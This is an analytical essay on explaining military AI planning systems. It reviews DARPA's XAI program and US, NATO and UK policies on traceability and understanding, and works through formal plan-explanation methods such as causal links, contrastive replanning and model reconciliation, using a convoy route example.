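### Choosing between two drones

The project closest to an actual military task came from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), whose partners included the Army Cyber Institute. Its system, COGLE (common ground learning and explanation), explains the behavior of simulated drones that deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. Gunning and Aha describe the aim as getting the system and its users to agree on which terms to use in explanations and what those terms mean.

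*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes a task in which users had to decide which of two imperfect AI-controlled drones was better for a mission. COGLE explained the advantages of a drone's plan ("What?"), why the better drone could achieve them ("Why?") and where on the map obstacles created risks that users might have overlooked ("Where?"). The users' task was a lot like that of a staff comparing two courses of action.

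The experiment tested whether explanations given after the decision taught users to pick the better drone by themselves. The effect was small. On reflection, Stefik and colleagues thought explanations would be more useful before a decision, while a person and an AI system are working on it together. They made this argument for tasks with many possible combinations, where it is hard to learn general lessons from a few cases.

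That suggestion is plausible, and it implies that explanations would be more useful in the commander's situation than in the debrief DARPA had in mind. But Stefik and colleagues proposed it after a disappointing result, and the experiment did not test it. The small effect is therefore evidence against using explanations to teach people about a system, but it leaves open whether they help someone who is about to choose a plan.

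### Explanations at several levels, and systems that take advice

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a system with one part that performs a task and another that explains it. According to Gunning and Aha, the performing part represents its task plan as a readable graph. The explaining part can give explanations at three levels: how the system put together its view of the situation, what would have happened if it had acted differently, and why it valued the action it chose. UCLA demonstrated this with robots carrying out tasks in virtual reality. The design is promising for planning because the explanation draws on the same graph that holds the plan.

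A team at the University of California, Berkeley, which worked on driving among other problems, distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which come from the model alone, from "rational" ones, which also take the user's beliefs into account. A reflexive explanation of the convoy's route might list travel time, fuel, road surface and the bridge, while a rational one would focus on the bridge, because that is the fact the commander lacks.

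Berkeley also built a system that accepts advice from its user. In a retrospective for *Applied AI Letters*, the program's managers and its lead evaluator call it "intriguing" that this ability raised users' trust beyond what explanations had achieved (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Higher trust doesn't by itself show that people used the system better. But the ability to take advice matters for planning, because a commander who learns from an explanation that the system's data is out of date needs a way to correct it.

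### How the program evaluated explanations

For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory and the psychologists at IHMC drew up a framework for the teams' experiments. Gunning and Aha list four conditions:

- people use the new system with its explanations;
- people use the same system without explanations;
- people use it with only some of the explanations;
- people use a state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself.

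This was a better design than the comparison in DARPA's solicitation. Comparing the new system with and without its explanations isolates the explanations' effect. Comparing the new system without explanations to the state-of-the-art system shows whether the teams gave up performance to make it explainable. But like the earlier plan, this design could not establish that explanations were "essential."

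The framework also included five measures of how well an explanation works. Four came from Gunning's 2016 briefing: users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task and appropriate trust. The fifth checked an explanation's features against criteria for a good explanation. That check and the satisfaction ratings are much easier to carry out than the other three measures, but they provide the least evidence of whether anyone made a better decision.

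Gunning and colleagues count three major evaluations, one in the first phase and two in the second, with about 12,700 participants over the whole program. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so, 85 percent of the total, did one on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. That's an impressive amount of testing for a field in which researchers had often relied on their own sense of what a good explanation was. But it is weak evidence about commanders, because people doing short online tasks lack an officer's knowledge and responsibility for the result.

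The program did not carry out two parts of its original plan. DARPA dropped the common test problems because it came to think that a variety of approaches in many domains would be more valuable. Gunning and colleagues write that IHMC's computational model of explanation "proved to be a bridge too far." IHMC produced descriptive models instead, which helped the teams design their experiments.

Dropping the common problems made the teams' results much harder to compare. If one team explains a strategy game to students and another explains drone flights to a different group, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the explanations, the tasks or the participants. Dropping them also meant that the developers went on testing their own systems.

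The laboratory responded with an "explanation scoring system," developed under Eric Vorm, who led the evaluation. It rated each experiment on its task, participants, hypothesis, data collection, analysis and several other features. This was a sensible way to raise standards across such different projects, but it rated study design, so a study could score well even if it found that explanations didn't help. The program ended without an overall finding on whether explanations worked, and the retrospective gives no overall estimate of their effect.

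### What the program left behind

Gunning and colleagues' firmest conclusion is that the program "demonstrated definitively" the importance of careful user studies for judging explanations. They are more guarded about explanations themselves, writing that there is no universal solution, that different users need different explanations, and that the field still lacks well-established measures of whether an explanation works. They also report some evidence that explainability can improve a system's performance. Their caution is more informative than their praise, because three of the four ran the program or its evaluation and the other gave it technical support.

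DARPA's most tangible product is the XAI Toolkit (XAITK), a public collection of the program's code, papers and reports. Its contents are uneven. The entry for Oregon State's review tool, *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, includes a demonstration video built around a single game. It describes the benefits as "believed to be domain-independent," but one game is not enough to establish that. An officer could not use such an item to examine a plan.

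Some of the work extended beyond DARPA. Researchers applied one team's tool for inspecting poisoned training data (data that someone has tampered with) to a dataset from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Khanna and colleagues, whose method began as an Army debrief, finished their experiment with additional money from a federally funded institute for AI in agriculture.

Gunning and colleagues also credit the program with stimulating research by people outside it. It probably did, given its size and the attention it received, but it is hard to say how much because interest was already growing. According to the retrospective itself, researchers had begun to develop several of the main techniques by 2015, before DARPA issued its call for proposals.

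There seems to be no published independent assessment of the program, and no public record of an armed service fielding one of its explanation systems. Some of the work may have gone into classified or commercial products without being publicly reported. But the published work from Oregon State and PARC concerns custom-built games and simulated drones, and in 2021 the program had no ready-to-use planning system that could explain a course of action to a military staff.

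## What do armed forces now require of planning systems?

Other defense organizations shared DARPA's view that people should understand military AI. Around the time DARPA's program ended, the US defense department and NATO adopted principles that include the words "traceable" and "explainability," and Britain later wrote "understanding" into its rules. Words like these can commit an armed force to very different things.

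A rule might require the system to explain each output, so the convoy's commander would learn that the northern bridge cannot carry loaded trucks. It might require records of how developers built and tested the system, or trained operators who know roughly how it works and where it tends to fail. Even if an army had complete records and excellent operators, the commander could still overrule the southern route because nobody had told her about the bridge.

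### Traceability in the US principles

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense (since rebranded by the Trump administration as the Department of War) adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For AI to be traceable, "relevant personnel" must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods." The principle also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. The department announced that the principles would apply to both combat and non-combat functions, so they cover planning tools as well as weapons.

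Everything on that list concerns the system as a whole. A logistics officer who had studied the route planner's manual, data sources and test record would probably have the understanding the principle requires, even if she couldn't say why the planner had just sent a convoy south. "Operational methods" might include how the planner compares routes in general, but the phrase is hard to read as covering its choice of a particular route.

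In a 2019 draft, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the department, wrote that "technical experts" should have this understanding. The version the department adopted says "relevant personnel," a broader group that can include commanders, but what they have to understand about a system is the same.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a more recent example of traceability in daily work, a software instruction that took effect in September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. They must also treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it much as they would code written by a person. Neither requirement depends on the AI explaining anything. The records help an investigator trace a fault to the model that produced it, and the review is meant to catch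 faults before anyone runs the code.

The instruction covers software rather than plans, but a staff could treat a machine-generated course of action the same way. It would record which model and data produced the plan, then screen and wargame the plan as usual. As with any wargame, the review could catch only problems the staff knew to look for.

### Explainability in the weapons directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that perform some of their functions, such as selecting targets, without an operator. Designers must give these weapons appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel." Scharre (2023), a specialist on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, notes that this clause was not in the original 2012 directive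 and connects it with the rise of deep learning.

The clause requires that personnel, rather than the system itself, be able to explain the technology and its data. An engineer who could tell an investigator how her team had trained a network, and on what data, would seem to satisfy it, even if the network produced no explanation of its individual decisions. How much explanation is "appropriate" depends on what could happen if the weapon attacked something by mistake or if an outsider interfered with it.

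The directive is more specific about the operator interface, which must make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. From this, an operator can learn what the weapon is doing, but not why it has picked one target over another. The department relies on rigorous verification and realistic testing for confidence that the weapon will behave as intended.

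The department's directive does not apply to planning tools, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems and, separately, unarmed platforms. It therefore doesn't cover the convoy's planner or software that proposes a plan of attack for people to carry out, although a bad plan of attack can kill as many soldiers as a faulty weapon.

The directive's scope may change. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition in the regulations. Depending on its wording, the directive could cover some strike-planning software for the first time, though it probably still wouldn't cover software that plans supply runs.

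### NATO's principle

NATO and its members have committed to six principles for the AI applications they "develop and consider for deployment." One is "Explainability and Traceability." Under this principle, as reproduced in Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent," partly through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle also includes verification and assessment.

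Despite the heading, these are all ways for people to review a system. A system that could explain each of its plans might be more "understandable," but a government could also meet the commitment with good documentation and thorough tests. The commitment isn't limited to weapons, so it covers planning tools too, and it applies to every stage of an application's life.

NATO wrote the principles in 2021, before language models could produce a convincing operation order. In a later strategy, NATO acknowledged that machine-written text had become hard to tell from human writing and restated the same six principles. It has also set up a review board to help put them into practice. The word "appropriately" leaves so much to judgment that the board's decisions and each member's national rules probably matter more than the principle itself.

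### Britain's rules for planning tools

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence policy known as JSP 936, explicitly covers decision-support tools for "Course of Action (COA) development," along with logistics planning, "mission tactics engines," and reinforcement-learning algorithms used in command and control. Common office software is exempt only if the material it produces carries little risk, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply to an officer who used an office assistant to draft a plan of attack.

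Its principle of understanding goes further than the American or NATO wording: "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals." The policy uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, so the mention of outputs looks like a requirement to explain plans.

The ministry then qualifies this heavily, accepting that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It says that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems" and therefore calls testing critically important. The ministry argues that people can still understand a system's performance and the overall risk of using it, even if nobody can explain a particular operation. The philosopher Nathan Wood similarly held that combatants need to predict when a system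 will work but don't need to explain its behaviour.

The argument suits some AI better than others. The ministry requires performance targets, demonstrated to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Suppose it wanted 95 percent confidence that a system makes a serious mistake less than once in 100 uses. If the tests are independent of one another and the system passes them all, the number of tests $n$ has to satisfy

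$$0.99^{n} \leq 0.05,$$

which gives $n = 299$. For software that detects tanks in photographs, 299 tests are cheap. For a tool that plans daily convoys, an army might collect that many results in a year, if the roads and threats stayed much the same. No army will carry out 299 division-sized river crossings to evaluate a planner, except in simulation.

So the ministry falls back on testing in a case where testing gives the least assurance. Some of its other provisions are more useful to a planning staff:

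- Projects must identify each group of people who deal with the AI and work out how much each group needs to understand.
- Documents produced with AI must state that AI was used.
- Where AI gives an operator "advice," the project should identify alternative sources of information and where they come from.
- Explanations should suit the needs of the people who receive them.

Under these rules, one project team could decide that commanders need the reasons for every plan and build the tool to provide them, while another could decide that a briefing on the tool's limits is enough. The provision on alternative sources comes closest to what the convoy's commander needs, because it might lead her to the engineers' report on the bridge. But its stated purpose is to help the ministry learn how much the AI influences an operator's decision, and the word "should" makes it a recommendation rather than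 a requirement.

The ministry makes other allowances for projects. When security or intellectual property prevents full visibility, as could easily happen with a planner built on a company's proprietary model, projects should find another route to sufficient understanding. Projects that cannot comply with a requirement may tailor the policy if they assess and manage the added risk. A cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state," because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

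The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What people have to understand | Explanation of each plan | Covers tools that fire nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | The technology, its development and its methods | Not required | Yes |
| US weapons directive (2023) | Technologies, data sources and system status | Not required | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | AI applications, through review and verification | Not specified | Yes |
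| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Systems and outputs, at a level each project sets | Only if the project decides users need it | Yes |

### The American turn toward speed

In a strategy memorandum to senior leaders and commanders on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the department's priorities, ordering an "AI-first" force and naming seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Planning software is therefore near the center of the strategy. Directive 3000.09 would cover an agent from this project that controlled a weapon, but not one that only drafted a campaign plan.

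Hegseth did not mention the 2020 principles or ask for systems that explain themselves. He did call for "interpretable results," but only from a separate project on deterrence. Under the heading "Responsible AI," he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

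The memorandum didn't repeal the earlier principles, but Hegseth told the department's AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with his directions, which could mean rewriting the principles, ignoring them or leaving them unchanged. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), his order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

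He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09 is a statute, so the board could presumably waive requirements that rest only on them. It cannot waive acts of Congress, and Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 established binding provisions on AI at the same time as the memorandum pushed for speed. A Senate panel has since approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, written after September 30, indicates that Congress had not settled the final act for fiscal year 2027.

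The part of the memorandum that matters most to a planning staff may be Hegseth's rule that the latest AI models should be in use within 30 days of their public release, which he made a primary criterion for buying them. This is understandable, since newer models are often much more capable, but frequent replacement undermines the main substitutes for explanation. A record of 299 successful tests applies only to the model that was tested, and an officer's sense of where the old model went wrong may mislead her about the new one. Developers could rerun automated tests within a month, but it is harder to speed up long practice with one particular machine, which Wood considered most important.

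The department will judge its projects by deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and these measures will largely determine future funding. Usage is a poor guide to appropriate trust, because a planning system would score very well on it if officers accepted its proposals without reading them. Effect on the mission is a better measure, but it is hard to establish what effect a plan had.

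President Trump followed with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject and put speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. It kept a demand for assurance, which Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, summarizes as requiring AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing throughout. A department can test for all four qualities without requiring a system to explain its output. Commanders remain responsible at every level.

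NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, 2026, but no new version seems to have become public, so the 2023 version is the latest available. Shortly after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect service members and allies if the new text compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

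His concern about testing matters for explanation because American policy has relied on tests and has never required a weapon to give reasons for each decision. If the department shortens the tests without adding explanations, commanders will have less assurance overall.

### Do projects follow the principles?

The 2020 principles are still official policy, but they have limited force. An October 14, 2026, report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a rare view of how projects apply them. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools to identify targets and improve tactical decisions. It asked about six tenets the department set out in 2021 to put its principles into effect.

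According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the projects reviewed had taken at least initial steps to follow the responsible AI tenets. Four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

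Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work, so they were more likely to overstate compliance than understate it. The tenets cover much more than traceability, so the four officials' answers don't show how many projects neglected users' understanding in particular. Still, if a project can leave the tenets out of its requirements, its contractor has little reason to build in anything they call for.

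The office responsible for helping projects had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department has accepted the GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter, so it has not formally abandoned the framework.

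### What commanders are getting

Some of the software reaching American units is not planning software, though officers may use it while they plan. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes the Maven Smart System as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time. In October 2026, according to the Vanguard, the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorized personnel their own Maven accounts. An officer who doubts that a detected object is a missile launcher can look at the image or send a drone to take another.

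Agent Network is closer to the convoy case. Hegseth wanted the intended users of each priority project to give a first demonstration within six months. On June 25, the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised commanders "faster access to better information" from a network of agents, with human judgment at the center of every targeting decision.

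Better information might include the reasons for a plan, but it doesn't have to. A screen that showed the southern road at 7 hours and the northern road at 10 would be fast and accurate, but it would leave the commander wondering why the system's estimate for the northern road was more than double her own.

A network of agents could make that question harder to answer. Suppose one agent reads the engineers' reports, another calculates travel times and a third picks the route. If the third agent receives only the two totals, it can truthfully report that south is three hours faster, but it can't mention the bridge. Someone would have to design the network to pass on the reasons as well as the totals. Under the British policy, when one AI interacts with others, people should understand its behavior in the context of the whole system. If the agents are language models, each can also write out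 reasons for its choice, but those reasons may not be reliable.

A change in targeting doctrine makes explanations from military AI more important. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The doctrine says a human initiates the action in current practice, and an official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for all critical operational decisions. The passage on AI initiating actions is in a chapter on the future and concerns targeting, not the planning of whole operations.

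If planning moved in the same direction, explanations would have to serve a different purpose. A commander who has to approve a plan can refuse until she has heard why it should work. If she is instead monitoring a system that is already acting, she needs to notice quickly that something is wrong, and the trucks may be on the road by the time she has read about the bridge. The revised doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them.

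## How can a planner explain its own plan?

None of these rules specifies how to make software explain a plan. Researchers have developed several methods for symbolic planners. All of them use the planner's written model, so they apply to a learned policy or a language model only if someone also writes a model of the problem it is solving.

### What makes a plan valid or optimal

A planning problem starts with a finite list of facts, such as "the convoy is at the base," each of which is true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an action $a$ by its cost $c_a$, its preconditions $\mathit{pre}(a)$ (the facts that must be true before it starts), the facts it makes true, $\mathit{eff}^+(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\mathit{eff}^-(a)$. If the preconditions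 hold in state $s$, the action produces the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathit{eff}^-(a)) \cup \mathit{eff}^+(a).$$

If an action's preconditions don't hold, nobody can carry it out. A planning problem also needs an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Developers often write this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which many planners can read.

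For the convoy, the initial state contains "convoy at base" and "engineers available." Driving north requires "convoy at base" and "bridge can carry loaded trucks." It makes "convoy at depot" true and "convoy at base" false. Driving south has the same effects but doesn't require the bridge. The goal is "convoy at depot."

A plan $\pi$ is valid in a model $M$ if every action's preconditions hold when that action begins and the goal is true at the end. The cost of a valid plan is the sum of its actions' costs,

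$$C(\pi, M) = \sum_{a \in \pi} c_a,$$

and an invalid plan has infinite cost. A plan is optimal if its cost equals $C^*_M$, the lowest cost of any plan in that model. In the system's model, driving straight north has infinite cost because the trucks can't cross the bridge. Driving south is optimal, with $C^*_M = 7$.

Whether a plan is optimal depends on the plan and the model, not on how the planner searched. A program can therefore justify choosing the southern road without retracing the search that found it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, separates explanations of the algorithm from explanations of the model. Pictures of the search tree, for example, mostly help the people who write planners, while the people who use plans usually want to know about the model.

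The survey gives two reasons why a plan might puzzle its user. She may have the same facts as the system but be unable to search the possibilities as thoroughly, or she may have different facts. A method that addresses one of these problems may do little for the other.

### Causal links: what each action is for

Suppose floods close the southern road. The planner now proposes that the engineers strengthen the bridge before the convoy drives north. A logistics officer asks why the engineers are going to the river.

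The planner can answer the officer with a chain of *causal links*. An action has a causal link to a later one if it makes true a fact that the later action requires, and nothing in between makes that fact false. The goal counts as a final action that requires the goal facts. Strengthening the bridge makes "bridge can carry loaded trucks" true, which driving north requires. Driving north makes "convoy at depot" true, which is the goal.

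A real plan contains many such links, and listing them all would make the useful ones hard to find. According to the survey, researchers have since found ways to pick out the smallest set of links that justifies every action.

Causal links can also reveal unnecessary actions. Chakraborti and colleagues prove in their 2017 paper that, if every action has a positive cost, each action in an optimal plan must supply at least one link. If an action supplied none, the planner could delete it and the rest of the plan would still work at a lower cost. For example, if the southern road were open and a planner proposed strengthening the bridge and then driving south, the engineers' work would supply no link, so an officer could remove it and save six hours.

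The chain shows why a plan should work, but not why it is better than another. Driving south and strengthening the bridge both give unbroken chains to the depot, but the chains don't show that one takes three hours longer than the other.

Causal links also capture only the conditions that a developer has written down. Van Lent and colleagues' training game, for example, had no record of why soldiers secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it. If a developer had written "perimeter secure" as a precondition of the assault, a planner could report that the soldiers surrounded the building so that they could assault it. But it could not tell a trainee why an assault requires a secure perimeter unless the developer had also modeled defenders who escape or call in reinforcements.

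### Contrastive explanation: planning again with the user's idea

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of what people ask about plans. Fifteen people watched videos of plans in three settings and asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. Participants most often asked why the plan used some action at all (75 questions). In another 35 questions, they asked why it used one action rather than another at a particular point. About 90 percent of the questions contrasted a specific decision with an alternative. The group was small, and the researchers assumed that participants knew the planning model well. A commander who didn't might ask more about the model itself.

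Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by planning again. The software turns the user's question into a constraint and adds it to the model, and the planner solves the new problem. A checking program confirms that the new plan is also valid in the original model. The interface then shows the two plans side by side with the differences in color.

When the convoy's commander asks "Why not north?", the constraint is that the plan must include driving north. The software adds a new fact, "convoy has driven north," to the effects of that action and then adds the same fact to the goal. The planner itself needs no modification, because it just receives a slightly different problem. It returns the best plan that satisfies the constraint:

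| | Original plan | Plan with "drive north" required |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Drive south (7 hours) | Strengthen bridge (6 hours), drive north (4 hours) |
| Total | 7 hours | 10 hours |

The commander expected to see 4 hours in the right-hand column. Instead she sees 10 and an action she hadn't thought of, which tells her that something is wrong with the bridge. She can then ask why the plan includes strengthening the bridge. The software forbids that action as well, which leaves no plan at all. From the two answers she can work out that loaded trucks can't cross the bridge as it stands.

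If the planner always finds the optimal plan, this comparison has a useful guarantee. Write $\phi$ for the constraint and $M \times \phi$ for the model with the constraint added. Every plan for $M \times \phi$ is also a plan for $M$, so

$$C^*_{M \times \phi} \geq C^*_M.$$

The user's idea can never take less time than the original plan, and in this case it takes three hours more.

In a larger plan, people may see that an alternative is worse without seeing why. Krarup and colleagues give the example of a warehouse where two robots, Jerry and Tom, must put two pallets on the right shelves. In the original plan, Jerry carries both pallets and the job takes 20.003 time units. A user might wonder why Tom, who passes the second pallet early on, doesn't pick it up. The planner's alternative, in which he does, takes 23.502 time units. The two schedules suggest that the alternative takes longer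 because only one robot can occupy a shelf at a time, so Jerry has to wait for Tom to move. But the user would have to work this out by comparing two lists of a dozen or so timed actions each.

The planner can also satisfy the constraint derived from a question without really answering the question. When asked why Tom didn't prepare a particular shelf, the planner had him prepare it and then carry on with the original plan. The extra action achieved nothing and lengthened the plan to 23.004. Krarup and colleagues devised a stricter constraint that uses causal links to require that the suggested action be part of a chain leading to the goal.

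Most planners for large problems don't guarantee optimal plans, so adding a constraint can lead to a better plan than the original. Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 constrained problems with randomly generated questions, and on the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans. In the most extreme case, replacing one action cut the duration of a plan for moving crates from about 256 to about 171 time units. This is an advantage for a planning staff, because an officer who questions a plan may uncover a better course of action. But a comparison that favors the original plan may prove little, since there may be a better alternative that the planner didn't find.

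The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for nearly all of them. A quarter of the questions that forbade an action went unanswered. A commander who got no alternative plan wouldn't know whether her idea was impossible or just hard to plan for. When the planner did find a plan, it usually took little longer than before. The median delay for each test problem was under four seconds, which is fast enough for a conversation. In a second test, most problems remained solvable after twelve questions in a row.

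The method needs no information about what the user believes, but the user and the system must share a vocabulary, because she can only ask about actions, facts and objects that have names in the model. If the model doesn't include ambushes, the commander can't ask for the route with the lower risk of one. She could still ask the planner to avoid a particular road, but the comparison wouldn't account for the risk of ambush.

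### Plan properties: what the user would have to give up

A commander usually cares about more than travel time. She may also want to keep the engineers free for another job or leave the southern road clear for another unit. In 2020 Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed explaining a plan by showing which of such wishes conflict.

A follow-up paper, *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020), formalizes the approach. The problem has hard goals, soft goals that the user would like to achieve, and a cost bound $b$. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves all the hard goals at a total cost of at most $b$. No one has to assign values to the soft goals. A soft goal can be any yes-or-no property of a plan, as long as a developer can turn it into a fact for the planner to achieve, much as Krarup and colleagues do with "convoy has driven north."

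Suppose the commander sets a bound of 12 hours. Two plans fit within it:

| Plan | Arrives within 8 hours | Engineers stay free | Southern road stays clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive south | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strengthen bridge, drive north | No | No | Yes |

If she asks why the convoy can't leave the southern road clear, the answer is that every plan within 12 hours that leaves it clear arrives late and ties up the engineers. In general, property $p$ excludes property $q$ if no plan within the bound has both. An exclusion is a stronger statement than replanning can provide because it covers every plan within the bound. Replanning compares the original with only one alternative, and the user may suspect that a better one exists.

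It also leaves the choice to her. Each plan in the table achieves something the other doesn't, so the software can't rank them without her priorities. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) argues that a planner should then return every plan that no other plan dominates, meaning that no other plan achieves all the same soft goals and more. This suits a planning staff, whose courses of action have to be distinguishable anyway. The paper also notes that users may care about the order in which a plan achieves its goals. For an army, taking a bridge before the town beyond it can be a very different operation from taking the town first.

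The answers depend heavily on the time limit. With a limit of 9 hours instead of 12, only the southern plan would remain, and the system would report that the southern road can't stay clear at all. A commander who had picked 9 hours casually could rule out an option she would have wanted.

The work can also grow quickly, since twenty properties have $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. Software doesn't have to test each one, because if two properties exclude each other, no plan can satisfy a larger set that contains both. But the analysis can't reveal the sacrifice of a property that nobody thought to list.

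### Model reconciliation: correcting the user's picture

With all these methods, the commander has to discover for herself that she has a fact wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues start from the listener's mistaken beliefs in their 2017 paper, which the US Office of Naval Research and NASA helped fund. They criticize earlier planners for explaining by "soliloquy," in which the software justifies a plan using its own model and ignores what the listener believes.

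One example is a warehouse robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot tuck in its arm for no apparent reason. The best explanation is the one fact she lacks, that the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves.

To make this precise, let $M^S$ be the system's model and $M^U$ the user's model, meaning the facts, actions, costs and goal as she understands them. The plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in $M^S$ but not in $M^U$. An explanation is a set of corrections to $M^U$, all of them taken from $M^S$, which gives a corrected user model $\widehat{M}$. The explanation is *complete* if

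$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}},$$

so that the plan is now optimal by the user's own lights.

Suppose the commander's model differs from the system's in three ways:

| | Commander's model | System's model |
|---|---|---|
| Northern bridge can carry loaded trucks | Yes | No |
| Time to strengthen the bridge | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Depot has a working crane | No | Yes |

The simplest complete explanation is to give her all three corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a model patch. It always works, but when two models differ in hundreds of ways it is far too long to read. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal. To find it, the software can try the possible sets:

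| Corrections | Fastest northern route in her model | Southern route | Is south optimal for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 7 hours | No |
| Strengthening time, crane, or both | 4 hours | 7 hours | No |
| Bridge, with or without crane | 8 + 4 = 12 hours | 7 hours | Yes |
| Bridge and strengthening time, with or without crane | 6 + 4 = 10 hours | 7 hours | Yes |

The system only needs to tell the commander that the northern bridge cannot carry loaded trucks. She still has the wrong figure for the engineers' work and the wrong idea about the crane, but neither mistake affects her choice of road.

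Chakraborti and colleagues point out that correcting only her mistakes about the actions in the plan can leave out what matters. In the convoy's case, it would correct nothing, because the plan's only action is driving south, which both models describe identically. Her mistake is about the road the convoy doesn't take.

How many corrections a minimal explanation can leave out depends on the problem. The 2017 paper tested the method on three standard planning domains, randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the system's model to create an imaginary user's model. For planetary rovers, correcting one or two of the ten differences between the models was enough. Stacking blocks required two or three corrections out of ten. In the logistics domain, which is closest to a convoy, the models differed in five ways and the smallest explanation needed four or all five corrections.

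A minimal explanation can also fail later, when the user learns something else. After hearing that the robot must tuck in its arm, the user might learn that it must crouch before moving. If the user doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, the plan now seems to be missing a step. To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues define a *monotonic* explanation, which remains complete whatever other true corrections the user later receives. For the robot, the monotonic explanation is that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso and that moving requires a crouch. The bridge fact is already monotonic, since correcting the user's other two mistakes leaves the southern road three hours faster.

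### What reconciliation demands of the system and the user

The search for a minimal explanation is slow. With $n$ differences there are $2^n$ possible sets of corrections, and the software may have to find an optimal plan for each set it tries. For one block-stacking problem, Chakraborti and colleagues report a search time of 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, 600 with seven and 6,850, or nearly two hours, with ten. Faster computers would help only a little with growth this fast, and a staff officer's picture of an operation could easily differ from a planner's model in more than ten ways.

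They also tried a faster search that replaces the optimality test with quick checks, such as whether every action supplies a causal link. This search did not guarantee completeness, and in two of the four logistics problems it stopped at three corrections when the exact search needed five.

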